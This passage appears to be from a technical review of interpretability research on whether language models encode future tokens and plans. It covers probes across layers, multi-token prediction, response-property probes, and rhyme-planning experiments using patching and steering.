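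| Position of the block | 6 layers | 14 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest layers | 42.74 | 42.21 |
| Middle layers | 44.14 | 44.01 |
| Last layers | 42.87 | 43.14 |

Feeding back middle-layer states helped by more than a point, while feeding back the last state helped little or not at all. Middle states may contain more information that is useful to the next position, but the comparison doesn't isolate this effect because the source and target layers move together, a problem it shares with Future Lens. A state from layer 18 that enters layer 13 has 18 layers left to process it, while a state from layer 30 that enters layer 25 has six.

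A version with all 30 layers in the block avoids this problem, since the last state enters at layer 1. It scored 43.36, above the ordinary model but below the best middle blocks. Later losses did reach the last state, so a lack of reward cannot explain why this version did worse than those blocks. The last state still had to feed the output head, which may conflict with its role in the loop. The longer loop may also be harder to train. Cai and colleagues had to approximate it during training and cut off the gradient after four steps. They also did not report repeated runs, which would show how much of a one-point difference is chance.

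They trained probes on the top few layers of both kinds of model, and the probes did better on the models with feedback. This is very close to a test of the narrowing hypothesis, but the probes predicted the +1 token, so they do not show whether the late layers kept more information about the token after it.

In *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*, Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026) feed back the model's output instead of a hidden state. They note that with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the chosen token can carry at most about 17 bits from the last layer to the next position. Their model, LIFT, also passes on the probabilities of the 1,024 most likely tokens. At "New", its input would show that "Manhattan" had been a strong alternative.

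LIFT did better than ordinary transformers trained on the same number of tokens, at sizes from 135 million to 1 billion parameters, so the probabilities for the +1 token evidently contain information that helps with later ones. But this result is a poor test of why late layers might lose such information. For most of training, Tirosh and colleagues give LIFT probabilities from another language model, so the loss on "York" does not reach LIFT's own last state at "in". In the last 10% of training, LIFT uses its own probabilities, but no gradient flows back through them. Training therefore rewards LIFT's last layer for encoding "York" no more directly than it rewards GPT-J's. LIFT's scores can improve even if its late layers contain nothing beyond a good +1 prediction.

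### Training on several tokens at once

Changing the loss is a more direct way to add the missing reward. In multi-token prediction, extra heads on top of the model predict later tokens during training. Teoh (2026), in *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right*, gives the usual form of the loss for K extra heads:

total loss = loss(+1) + (λ/K) · [loss(+2) + … + loss(+(K+1))]

The number λ sets the weight of the later tokens. Teoh numbers the heads so that k=1 predicts the +2 token. All the heads build on shared layers, called the trunk, so the loss on "York" now reaches the trunk's last state at "in" without going through a later position. According to Teoh, developers have trained DeepSeek-V3, Nemotron 3, GLM-5, Kimi K3 and other models this way. Pal and colleagues' findings in GPT-J, which has no such heads, may therefore not hold for many current models.

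A suitable test would train two models that differ only in whether they have extra losses for predicting later tokens, and compare +2 probes at every layer. If the late decline occurs because training doesn't reward keeping information about those tokens, it should shrink or disappear in the model with the extra losses.

In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), models that predict four tokens have a trunk three layers shorter than usual, to make room for the extra heads. The top of that trunk therefore corresponds to a late layer of an ordinary model but not the last, which matters for the comparison. If the +1 token has its own head above the trunk, the state at the end of that head is still trained only to predict the +1 token, as in GPT-J.

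A model can also satisfy a +2 loss without looking any further ahead. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction*, analyse a simplified one-layer model that learns to find paths through a network of points. In their model,

scores for the +2 token = (scores for the +1 token) · T

where T is a learned matrix. They show that training moves T towards a table of which points are neighbours. In terms of the running example, T would hold the fact that "York" often follows "New". The +2 loss also changes the rest of the model. It strengthens links that the training paths never showed directly, which improves the choice of the +1 token. But a state that contains only the scores for the +1 token is enough to produce the scores for the +2 token, so the +2 probes could improve with no gain in information beyond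 the next token.

Zhong and colleagues also propose a variant that would suit a stricter test. It adds the vector for the true +1 token to the state before predicting the +2 token. Since the +2 head is given "New" anyway, the state reduces the loss mainly by supplying other information that helps predict "York".

Multi-token training can also make the +1 prediction worse, as Mehra and colleagues found when they fine-tuned models on both tokens. Teoh's results suggest that at least some of this apparent conflict comes from noise in training rather than from the two predictions competing for space in the same state. Teoh splits the gradient that a later head receives into two parts. One pulls the head towards the prediction that the model will make once it has read the intervening tokens. The other, which is noisy, depends on which token happened to come next in the training text. Removing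 the noisy part from the signal to the trunk improved +1 predictions at every size from 167 million to 1.2 billion parameters, compared with standard multi-token training. From 689 million parameters upwards, it also improved predictions for later tokens.

*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measures information about later tokens inside models trained with and without the later losses. It compresses everything a model has computed for a prompt, in all layers below the last, into a short code and estimates how much information the code contains about each later token. For text generated from a formal grammar, the code was informative mainly about the next few tokens. For long path-finding problems, it was informative about tokens much further ahead in both kinds of model. Ordinary next-token training can therefore be enough for a model to store information about distant tokens below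 its last layer if the task requires it, as in the sine task. But because the code combines all those layers, the results don't show whether the later losses changed the upper ones. Testing that would require computing a separate code for the last few layers and comparing it between the two kinds of model.

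## Signals about the whole response, which do not all fade in late layers

The state at the end of a prompt can also contain information about the whole response, such as its length or which answer it will give. If the late layers discard whatever does not help predict the +1 token, this information should fade there too. Probes for a response's length do partly decline in the last layers, but probes for its content do best in the late layers.

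### Probes for six properties of a response

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected full responses to prompts from twelve datasets. They trained probes to predict six properties of the responses from the hidden states at the end of the prompt.

| Property | The model's task | What the probe predicts | Datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Answer a general request | Number of tokens | UltraChat, AlpacaEval |
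| Reasoning steps | Solve a mathematics problem in steps | Number of steps | GSM8K, MATH |
| Character | Continue a story with a new animal | One of four animals | TinyStories, ROCStories |
| Final answer | Explain briefly, then choose an option | One of five letters | CommonsenseQA, SocialIQA |
| Confidence | Analyse a hard question, then answer it | Whether the answer is right | MedMCQA, ARC-Challenge |
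| Factual consistency | Discuss a claim, then take a position | Whether the position matches the truth | CREAK, FEVER |

They excluded responses that revealed the content immediately, for example by naming the animal in the first two words. They use "confidence" to mean whether the answer is correct, not how sure the model is.

The models were the 7B and 8B sizes of Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2, each in a base version and a version fine-tuned to follow instructions. The probes were neural networks with one hidden layer.

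Dong and colleagues present the scores only in charts. The probes beat random guessing on all four classification tasks, where guessing would score 25% for the animal, 20% for the final answer, and 50% for confidence and factual consistency. Predicted lengths and step counts correlated strongly with the true ones in the fine-tuned models and more weakly in the base models. Small probes were enough, as accuracy levelled off at about 8 hidden units for confidence and factual consistency, 16 for length and steps, and 32 for the animal and the final answer.

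The probes also worked on datasets they had not been trained on. For example, a probe trained on GSM8K predicted step counts on MATH that correlated strongly with the true counts, though its predictions were less accurate. The classification probes also stayed above chance on unfamiliar datasets.

### Which properties fade

Dong and colleagues then trained probes on each layer separately and chose the best probe size for each. The six properties followed three different patterns.

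| Property | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, reasoning steps | Weak | Peak | Partial decline |
| Character, final answer | Weaker than later | Weaker than later | Peak |
| Confidence, factual consistency | Weak only in the first few | About level | About level |

Only the curves for length and reasoning steps resemble the curve Pal and colleagues found for the +2 token in GPT-J. The animal and the final answer became easier to decode in the late layers, sometimes gradually and sometimes in a sudden jump.

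Suppose the model is about to continue a story with "As she strolled through the park, she noticed a squirrel". At the end of the prompt, the +1 token is "As", and "squirrel" is many tokens away. Probes detect the animal best in the late layers, which is hard to reconcile with a general decay. If these layers kept only what helps predict "As", the animal should become harder to detect there. A decline in information about response length therefore can't come from a process that removes all information about later text.

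A late peak is compatible with a drop in the last layer, the only one where the gradient argument predicts a loss of reward, but it is evidence against a steady decline from the middle layers onward.

The probes used states from within the response as well as from the end of the prompt, which weakens the evidence. To get more data, Dong and colleagues cut responses off several tokens before the animal, the chosen option or the end of the text, and added the states from those points. Close to the word "squirrel", predicting the animal is almost the same task as predicting the next token, which in GPT-J is easiest to recover from the last layer. Some of the late peak may come from these states.

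For the final answer, the added states may even come after the answer has appeared in the text. In one of the paper's examples, the model explains that someone who wants to be around people "would go to a populated area" and then chooses "B) populated areas", so the answer is already in the text a few tokens before "B". A layer curve for only the states at the end of the prompt would show whether the late peak remains.

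The added states also affect the curve for reasoning steps. The label is the number of steps remaining, so a probe could do fairly well just by distinguishing the start of a solution from its end. The decline in the last layers might then reflect a loss of information about position in the response more than about any plan for the rest.

Probe accuracy for the animal and for confidence was high at the start of a response, lower in the middle and high again near the end. Dong and colleagues suggest that models begin with an overall plan, then concentrate on local wording, and return to the plan as the context builds up. But the probes were trained mostly on states near the start and end, which may also explain the pattern. States in the middle could hold the same information in a form that these probes could not detect.

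### A plan or a property of the question

A probe can also predict properties of a response without finding anything like a plan. A question about why oceans matter calls for a longer answer than a question about a date, a harder mathematics problem takes more steps, and an obscure medical question is more likely to get a wrong answer. A probe would therefore do better than random guessing on several of the six properties even if the model's state contained only the topic and difficulty of the question.

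The tests on new datasets do not rule out the possibility that the probes estimated difficulty rather than detected a plan. They show that the probes did not depend on quirks of one dataset, but problems vary in difficulty in both GSM8K and MATH, so a probe that estimated difficulty would transfer between them too.

Dong and colleagues also prompted the models to estimate the length of their answers before writing them. The base models' estimates barely correlated with the actual lengths, and most of the fine-tuned models did only slightly better. The probes did much better than both groups of models. The models' states evidently contained information that the models could not report, but that information could still be about features of the question that correlate with answer length.

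Larger models gave better results than smaller ones of the same family, at least for response length and the choice of animal. This doesn't distinguish between the explanations either, because a larger model might both plan more and represent the question more fully.

Topic and difficulty could explain some properties better than others. They could explain confidence well, since difficulty is closely related to whether an answer is right. They could also explain why the confidence curve stays level, because features of the question's wording could be available after a few layers and stay readable. Topic and difficulty could explain length and reasoning steps too, so the decline of those signals in the last layers might reflect a loss of information about the question.

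Topic and difficulty explain predictions of the final answer less well. A question can be about places people go, or be easy, whether its answer is B or D. To predict the letter from a state at the end of the prompt, the probe needs some trace of the model's solution. The animal in a story is an intermediate case, since a park setting makes a squirrel more likely but leaves other options open. The late peak therefore occurs for the properties that topic and difficulty explain least well, which makes it better evidence about future text than the flat curve for confidence, apart from the problem with the added states.

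Random guessing is the only baseline in these experiments. A stronger baseline would be a probe of the same size that reads an embedding of the prompt from a separate text encoder. Another check would use Llama 3's states to predict the length of Mistral's responses to the same prompts. If the probe predicted Mistral's response lengths as well as Llama 3's, it would probably be detecting a property of the prompt. Both checks would compare how much information a probe can use, since the prompt fully determines each response.

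In *LARFT*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained models to count the words in their own outputs and to write to a requested length. They then fitted a regression to predict response length from Qwen2.5-7B's states at each layer. At the first generated token, the correlation was negligible in the shallow layers and rose sharply around layer 10. Unlike Dong and colleagues, they mention no decline after that.

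At the last generated token, response length was readable from layer 2 onward. The length then describes text already written and may help determine whether the model stops, which could explain why it remains readable in the late layers.

The result at the first token may depend on the prompts. In training, each prompt specified a length between 10 and 4,000 words. If the test prompts also specified a length, the probe could predict the response length from the requested number, and would do best on the model that followed the request most closely. Zhang and colleagues got the highest correlation from the model they had trained to follow length requests.

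### The coming paragraph

Pochinkov and colleagues tried to reconstruct the whole next paragraph, rather than a property chosen in advance, from the states at the blank line before it. They used Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers. In one method, they transplanted the states from all layers into an otherwise empty prompt. In the other, they trained a linear map from the model's activations to a vector of 1,024 numbers, which a separate system called SONAR turns into text.

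They compared the reconstructions with paragraphs that the model wrote when given an empty prompt, the first few tokens of the original paragraph, or the whole preceding text. The table gives the average cosine similarity between embeddings of the new and original paragraphs, followed by ratings from GPT-4o-mini.

| Source of the paragraph | Similarity | At least a related subject | At least some shared supporting facts |
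|---|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 0.20 | 4% | – |
| Copied states | 0.43 | 43% | 15% |
| Linear map | 0.55 | 76% | 3% |
| First 5 tokens | 0.50 | – | 17% |
| First 10 tokens | – | 51% | – |
| Whole preceding text | 0.82 | 99% | 79% |

The linear map usually recovered the subject but rarely the details. The copied states were less reliable, though sometimes more specific. For example, when the original paragraph was about finding migraine triggers, the linear map produced a repetitive paragraph about managing migraines, while the copied states led to a paragraph about sleep. On the similarity measure, both methods did about as well as a model given the first five tokens.

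The linear map used only activations from the last 12 layers, so information about the next paragraph's subject is available in the upper part of the model. These activations were the vectors that attention and the feed-forward networks add to the residual stream, not the residual stream itself. A layer cancels a feature by adding its opposite, and a linear map can recover the subject from that opposite just as well. The result therefore doesn't show whether these layers add or remove the information, or how much of it remains in the final state.

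Paragraphs in the same document also tend to share a subject, so a state that contained only the subject of the text so far would do better than an empty prompt. The scores alone therefore do not show that the states contain anything specific to the next paragraph.

Pochinkov and colleagues addressed part of this problem by testing Gemma 2 9B on pairs of paragraphs about unrelated topics, such as blockchain followed by Mayan architecture. They copied the states from single tokens near the break and measured how similar the resulting text was to the second paragraph. Over 20 pairs, the average similarity was 0.12 for tokens before the break, 0.48 for the blank line and 0.65 for tokens after it. The states at the blank line therefore already contain information about the new topic, not just about how the old one would continue. However, the model may have taken the new topic directly from its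 prompt, which named the topics of both paragraphs in the experiment with kidney disease and monster trucks.

When Pochinkov and colleagues replaced a token five places before the natural break with a blank line, the similarity from that position was 0.45. Despite the low score before the natural break, the model could evidently retrieve the next topic from earlier positions as soon as it encountered a break. Without the blank line, a readout of that single position would have recovered very little.

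They also tried to recover an outline of a whole document from the state after the prompt. With a linear map, the outline matched the document's subject at least moderately 54% of the time, but overlapped even minimally in detail only 24% of the time. The prompts described the document and its topics, so much of the match in subject could have come from them. In this small model, the methods found little about the text beyond the next paragraph.

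### Information shared with later states

Random puzzles can rule out topic as an explanation. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) used them to examine how much a model computes about later tokens before it starts to write. Their study appears under two titles, *Language Model Planning from an Information Theoretic Perspective* and *Internal Planning in Language Models*.

The code that summarizes a prompt's states below the last layer takes one of 256 values. A second code, with 64 possible values, summarizes the last-layer state at a later position. By counting how often each pair of codes occurs together, they estimate the mutual information I between the two and normalize it:

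nMI = I(prompt code; later code) / largest I in the same experiment

A value of 1 therefore marks the strongest relationship in an experiment. It doesn't mean that the prompt code determines the later state, and values from different experiments are not comparable.

In sentences from an artificial grammar, nMI was highest for the state that predicts the +1 token and fell to about a fifth of that value by the state that predicts the +11 token. Much of this grammar is local, so there is little need to prepare tokens far in advance.

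The puzzles gave a different result. Each prompt lists a network's connections in random order, as pairs of numbers, and the model must write a route from point 1 to point 2. In the short version, the route has two intermediate points, and the prompt code was more informative about the second than about the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal. In the long version, the code remained informative about all four intermediate points.

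Each puzzle had two correct routes from start to goal, with no points in common in between, and a decoy route that led elsewhere. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measured the ratio of the information in the prompt code about the correct route the model did not write to the information about the decoy. For a model trained only to predict the next token, this ratio was 7.6 in the short puzzles and 1.45 in the long ones. The model solved 92% of the short puzzles and 60% of the long ones.

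The points were numbered at random, so general information about the topic cannot explain these ratios. The model must have computed something about which points lead to the goal. The ratios are therefore stronger evidence of computation about later tokens than results from probes for length or confidence, although they come from small models trained specifically on these puzzles.

Because the prompt code combines layers, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compared them separately, using an eight-layer model trained on ordinary web text. They compressed blocks of 16 neighbouring positions, one layer at a time, and measured how much information each block shared with the last-layer states at the end of the prompt and one position later. Blocks from the last layer shared the most information with both states. They describe this as consistent with Future Lens, but Pal and colleagues found the last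 layer most informative only for the +1 token.

The result is only weak evidence against the narrowing hypothesis because of the choice of target. When the target is the last-layer state at the end of the prompt, the nearest block at the last layer contains that state, so the block's high score is almost guaranteed.

For the next position, the target is the whole last-layer state, which includes more than the prediction made from it. In the running example, this is the state at "New", which depends heavily on the token "New". A state at "in" that contained only the next token would therefore already share a lot of information with the target. "New" is easiest to read from the last layer, so that layer could score higher than earlier layers even if it held no information beyond the next token.

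Like InfoRidge, the compression is sensitive to large components of the states. It is trained to reconstruct the vectors accurately, so its codes tend to keep features such as a topic shared by neighbouring positions. The codes could omit a small component that indicates "York" even if a probe trained to find it would succeed.

The relative scale makes it hard to tell how much information the codes contain about any specific later token. On the grammar task, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also trained neural-network probes on the states of a larger model of about 300 million parameters. These probes predicted only the +1 token clearly better than chance, even though nMI in the same model declined more gradually. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues attribute the failure to the difficulty of training a probe on so many numbers at once. Another possibility is that the states contained little information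 about the later tokens in absolute terms, which nMI would not show.

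## What the layer pattern implies for detecting planning

A successful probe is only a first step in detecting a plan, because a plan must also affect what the model goes on to write. Rhyming couplets have become the usual test because the rhyme comes at the end of the line, so researchers can check whether the earlier words lead up to it. The results depend heavily on which layers and positions they examine.

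### Planning and improvising

Suppose a model is given the line "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and continues with "and hoped that dawn would end the night." It could have produced the same couplet in two ways. It could have selected "night" at the end of the first line and written the second line to fit, or it could have written most of the second line without selecting a rhyme, then attended back to "fright" and picked a word that fit. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts et al., 2025) calls the first strategy planning and the second improvisation.

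Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for planning. In forward planning, an internal representation of a word or concept causes the model to produce it at least two tokens later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write earlier words that make the later one fit. For example, a model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "The capital of Texas". If removing that representation stops the model from writing "Austin" after "is", this is forward planning, but not backward planning, because the model would have written "is" anyway.

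Both conditions are causal, so decoding a future token is not enough to show planning. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that outputs the sequence 0, 2, 4, 6. A probe could predict many of its future tokens, but the task requires no planning.

Ma and Rui use two weaker definitions. Under the first, a layer and position hold a planning-compatible representation if a probe can recover the rhyme word there much better than at other positions. Under the second, a layer and position are a causally active planning site if replacing the state there with one from a run with a different rhyme makes the output follow that rhyme. Neither definition sets a condition on the words before the rhyme, so neither requires backward planning.

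Even if the narrowing hypothesis is right and late layers narrow to the +1 token, they may still carry information about a later word in cases of backward planning. Hanna and Ameisen use the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", which the model should continue with "an accountant". The noun determines the article, so information about the noun helps predict the +1 token. Narrowing would mainly remove plans at positions where they do not affect the next word, as in pre-caching.

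### Probes at the end of the first line

Ma and Rui had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 1,200 couplets, removed the second lines, and let each model complete them. They used 1,000 couplets for training and 200 for validation. For every layer, they trained linear probes to predict the rhyme word of the model's own second line from the states at three kinds of position:

- the last word of the first line, such as "fright"
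- the newline, the token that ends the first line
- the positions in the second line, as the model writes it.

In Qwen3-32B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B, probes at the first two positions did much better than probes in the second line. They also did much better than the same group's +8 probes on ordinary text, which predict tokens about equally far ahead.

To compare model sizes, Ma and Rui took the layer with the largest gap in accuracy between the newline and the first position in the second line. In the Gemma-3 family, this gap grew from 0.11 in the 1B model to 0.38 in the 27B model. In the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families, it was indistinguishable from zero in models up to 8B and clearly above zero in the largest models. Picking the best layer inflates these gaps somewhat, and larger models usually have more layers to pick from, but this is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 0.38.

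The comparison with ordinary text does not show that the models had chosen a rhyme word. In a couplet, the first line contains "fright", which leaves few likely rhymes. If attention copies "fright" to the newline, a probe there can predict "night" even if the model hasn't computed anything about the end of the second line. Ma and Rui similarly caution that the newline may just accumulate information about the rhyme word that nothing later uses.

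### Patching the rhyme word and the newline

Ma and Rui therefore patched the states, copying them from one run into another. For a pair of first lines ending in "fright" and "fear", they copied states from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and checked whether the second line then ended in a word that rhymes with "fear", such as "appear". They used five pairs of lines and generated 20 completions per pair for each layer and position.

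In Gemma-3-27B, patching the rhyme word was highly effective in the early layers, but the effect dropped sharply around layer 30 of 62. At the same depth, patching the newline began to work. The new rhyme appeared in 63% of completions at layer 33, with a 95% interval of 48% to 78%. Ma and Rui call this a handoff from the rhyme word to the newline.

The other 13 models showed no handoff. A second version of the experiment patched all layers at one position together. The table gives the percentage of completions with the new rhyme.

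| Model | All layers at the rhyme word | All layers at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |

Probe accuracy at the newline was a poor guide to whether a model used the information there. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B had strong probe results, but replacing all the activations at the newline almost never changed the rhyme. In the Gemma family, the probes found a positive gap at every size, but patching the newline had no effect in the 12B model and a large effect in the 27B model.

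Ma and Rui found that five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carry information about the rhyme from the rhyme word to the newline. Three of them attend almost exclusively from the newline to the rhyme word. Ma and Rui replaced only the rhyme word's state, recorded these heads' outputs at the newline, and inserted only those outputs into an otherwise normal run. This changed the rhyme in 57% of completions, about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole state at layer 33. Doing the same with random sets of heads had no effect.

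Replacing any single head's output had no measurable effect, and replacing the outputs of the three heads with the strongest attention together had almost no effect. The remaining heads presumably still carried the original rhyme, which outweighed the new one. Someone testing heads one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered.

Five pairs of lines are a small sample. At layer 33, the rate ranged from 40% to 90% between pairs, and an interval based on five pairs is unreliable. The contrast between 67% and nearly zero is large enough to hold despite the small sample, but the exact peak and the 90% figure are less certain. Ma and Rui repeated the test on much more data with steering vectors, which add the average difference between states for two rhymes. Steering at the newline between layers 30 and 40 of Gemma-3-27B produced the new rhyme 85% to 95% of the time.

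As controls, Ma and Rui inserted either a vector of zeros or a state from an unrelated sentence about the weather at the position of the rhyme word. Neither produced the new rhyme, so disturbing the model's state does not by itself explain the effect. But the experiment tests only the rhyme. The prompts already included the first three words of the second line, such as "and hoped that", and Ma and Rui did not measure whether the words that followed prepared for the new rhyme.

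### Why the effect depends on the layer

In Gemma-3-27B, the state at the rhyme word may still contain the rhyme after layer 30, even though changing that state no longer has much effect. Heads in layer 30 read the states after layer 29, so by the time a new state is inserted after layer 30, all five heads have already copied the original rhyme to the newline.

The effect of patching on later tokens must vanish at the last layer in every model, as it does for Future Lens transplants. So patching there can't distinguish a state that contains a lot of information about a later word, such as "night", from one that contains none.

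Ma and Rui write that they swept all layers of the other two models, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, and that patching the rhyme word was uniformly effective at every layer. This cannot be true of the state after the last layer, so either the sweep stopped before it or the effect falls at the very end and their description omits this. They describe the steering experiment more cautiously, referring to "every swept layer". Rates for the last five or ten layers would show how late these models still read the rhyme word.

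Ma and Rui also report that probes at the rhyme word peak early and get worse in later layers. If the effect does stay high through most of the upper layers, the later states in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B would still determine the rhyme even though probes recover the rhyme word from them less well. Falling probe accuracy would then not mean that the model had stopped using the state.

### Steering rhymes in other models

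*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, began the work on couplets. They used a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network that approximates the model's feed-forward computations with a large set of features, few of which are active at once. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the newline, Lindsey and colleagues found features for both "rabbit" and "habit". When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit". They could also make the line end in an unrelated word, "green", by inserting features for it.

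Suppressing "rabbit" changed the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself, so the example meets both conditions for planning. But the evidence is a few examples from one closed model, and Maar and colleagues point out that Lindsey and colleagues did not analyse the last word of the first line. The study by Lindsey and colleagues therefore shows that the newline matters in Haiku, but not that the information moved there from the rhyme word, as Ma and Rui's account suggests it did.

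Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. They sorted words into ten rhyme families, such as words that rhyme with "night", and averaged a model's states over 85 first lines for each. To steer from family A to family B, they added this vector at one layer and one position:

1.5 · (average state for lines ending in B − average state for lines ending in A)

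Steering the last word of the first line worked in all 23 models. In most of them, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the correct rhyme did without steering. Steering the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

These results support Ma and Rui's finding about Gemma 3 27B but make it harder to attribute to model size. A 9B model from the previous Gemma generation uses the newline, while Llama-3.1-70B does not. How Google built or trained these models may matter more than the number of parameters. Maar and colleagues also found that steering the last word typically worked in lower layers, whereas Ma and Rui report an effect at every layer they swept in Qwen3-32B, a model both groups tested.

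The groups also differ on how much Gemma 3 27B depends on the newline. Maar and colleagues blocked attention to the rhyme word, to the newline, or to both. The model could no longer complete couplets well when both were blocked. With only one blocked, it still rhymed and planned well, although it did best with access to both. Patching the newline can therefore change the rhyme even though the model can rhyme well without attending to it. These results are compatible because patching makes the newline supply a different rhyme, while blocking attention stops it from supplying any.

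At the end of the first line, the models may represent a sound more than a word. Maar and colleagues steered between "night" and "light", which belong to the same rhyme family. This changed the probability of a given word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B, a smaller effect than steering between rhyme families. A representation of words that sound like "night" could guide a line towards a rhyme without determining which word completes it.

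### Whether the words before the rhyme prepare for it

The studies disagree most about backward planning. Maar and colleagues tested for it by removing the first line and the last word of the second line, then letting the model fill in that word again. For example, the model might see only "And stood for years, enduring every", to test whether it still writes "trick". If the model restores the original rhyme family more often than other families, the words before the rhyme must favour that family.

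All 23 models did better than chance on this test. Lines written under steering led back to the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines led back to the original one. In one example, Gemma 2 9B continued a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Even a reader who hasn't seen the first line could guess "light" from "bathed in a golden".

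Maar and colleagues also found two attention heads in Gemma 2 9B that carry the rhyme into the second line. They steered the model at the newline and recorded these heads' outputs. Inserting only those outputs into an unsteered run reproduced 59% to 93% of the steering effect in four couplets. They measured the effect partway through the second line, where the steered and unsteered lines diverge, so the heads affect words that come before the rhyme.

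Hanna and Ameisen reached a more negative conclusion for five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They used transcoders to find features for the sounds of the first line's rhyme, then suppressed these features at the end of the line and amplified those from another couplet. The 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with normal rhyming accuracy of up to 60%. Hanna and Ameisen count this as forward planning.

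They then removed the last word from both the original second line and the one written under steering, and measured how often a steered model completed each with the new rhyme. If the line written under steering prepared for that rhyme, the model should complete it with the rhyme more often than it does the original. The rates were about the same. In the typical mechanism they describe, the model writes most of the second line with little planning. Near the end, features that detect the approaching line break make the model attend back to the first line and retrieve the rhyme sound.

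The two tests measure slightly different things. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and counted any preparation for the rhyme, including a single word just before it. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the new line helped a model they were already steering towards the new rhyme. That model has another source of information about the rhyme, which may hide a modest contribution from the words before it. By their own account, their rule for identifying rhyme features misses many of them, so the intervention may have left part of the original plan in place.

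Both results would make sense if models mostly prepare only a short distance ahead. In a minority of couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found features for the specific rhyme word that became active shortly before it, as in the phrase "in the night". When they amplified such features in ordinary stories, larger models more often produced phrases that fit the word, such as "a recurring dream". But even in the 14B model, only about 10% of outputs contained the word, were coherent and showed this kind of preparation. A model that prepares only the last few words could pass Maar and colleagues' test even if the rhyme had no influence on most of its second line.

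### Plans for the next few words

Hanna and Ameisen found clearer backward planning over a shorter distance. On 458 descriptions like the accountant example, the smallest Qwen-3 models always chose "a", while the 14B model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. Suppressing features for the planned noun made correct uses of "an" less likely, and amplifying those features corrected many errors.

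The noun features raise the score for "an" mostly through later features, some of which promote "a" or "an". Hanna and Ameisen found that changing the noun features had much less effect when all other features were frozen. A second task shows that a model can represent a later word without using it to choose an earlier one. When asked how many dogs were left, small models gave the right number but wrote "there are 1 dog".

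Maar and colleagues added a control that separates a plan from its effect on the next word. They asked Gemma 3 27B how many keys were left after four of seven were lost, and began the answer with "Now there". Steering towards the answer "1" made the model write "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. To test whether "is" alone led the model to write "1", they typed "is" into the prompt without steering, and the model never wrote "1". The steering vector must therefore have carried information about the number beyond what the word "is" implies. This prompt was a favourable case, and steering changed the number much less often across the whole test.

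Nainani and colleagues looked for plans of any length in Gemma 2 2B, using features from sparse autoencoders, which also split activations into features that are rarely active. To count as a plan for a later token, a feature has to pass two tests:

- It raises that token's score when multiplied by the unembedding matrix.
- Suppressing it changes the next token, changes at least one token in between, and removes the later token from the output.

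Given the line about the carrot, the model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No feature passed both tests. Features for "habit" affected the output only immediately before that word, so Nainani and colleagues classify this couplet as improvised.

However, the first test looks for a specific token, and some of the model's features for this couplet were for sounds. If the model had planned a sound instead of a word, as the steering results suggest other models do, the test could have missed it. The test also uses the logit lens, which works poorly in early layers, and the features came only from feed-forward networks.

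On short programming tasks that the model could solve, they found both planning and improvisation. Of 60 tasks, they classified 13 as planned and 11 as improvised. In one task, the model had to sort pairs by their second element, which in Python requires the index "1". Suppressing a feature for "1" at the word "sorted" made the model close the bracket early and omit the sorting rule.

Some of these features appear so early that they may not be plans. The feature for "1" was in the first layer, and in another task a first-layer feature for "2" was active at the word "find" in the instructions. By that layer, the model has done very little computation from which to form a plan. Suppressing such a feature may change how the model interprets the task, which would also change the next token and remove the later one, so these tests cannot distinguish this effect from suppressing a plan.

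### What each result permits one to conclude

Suppose a researcher tests whether a model has planned "night" by the end of the line about fright, and a patch at the newline fails in the last few layers. In the last layer, the patch would fail whether or not the model had planned the word. A few layers lower, the failure shows only that the remaining heads do not carry a rhyme from the newline to the second line. Heads in earlier layers may have already done so. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the rhyme word only in the top half of the model would have little effect, although this word normally determines the rhyme.

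A decline in probe accuracy in the final layers, even to complete failure, is not evidence that the model doesn't plan. As the model writes the second line, it can attend to the newline's state at every layer below the last. "Night" could be easy to recover after layer 33 and guide the whole line, even if a probe could not find it after layer 62.

A successful probe in the middle layers shows that a linear readout can predict the rhyme from the state at that position. But the model may make almost no use of that state, as Llama-3.1-70B shows. The probe may also have decoded the first line's last word, such as "fright", and predicted its usual rhyme. A researcher could check this by collecting first lines that all end in "fright" but lead the model to different rhymes, such as "night" and "light". A probe that still predicted the right rhyme for each line would be using more than the last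 word.

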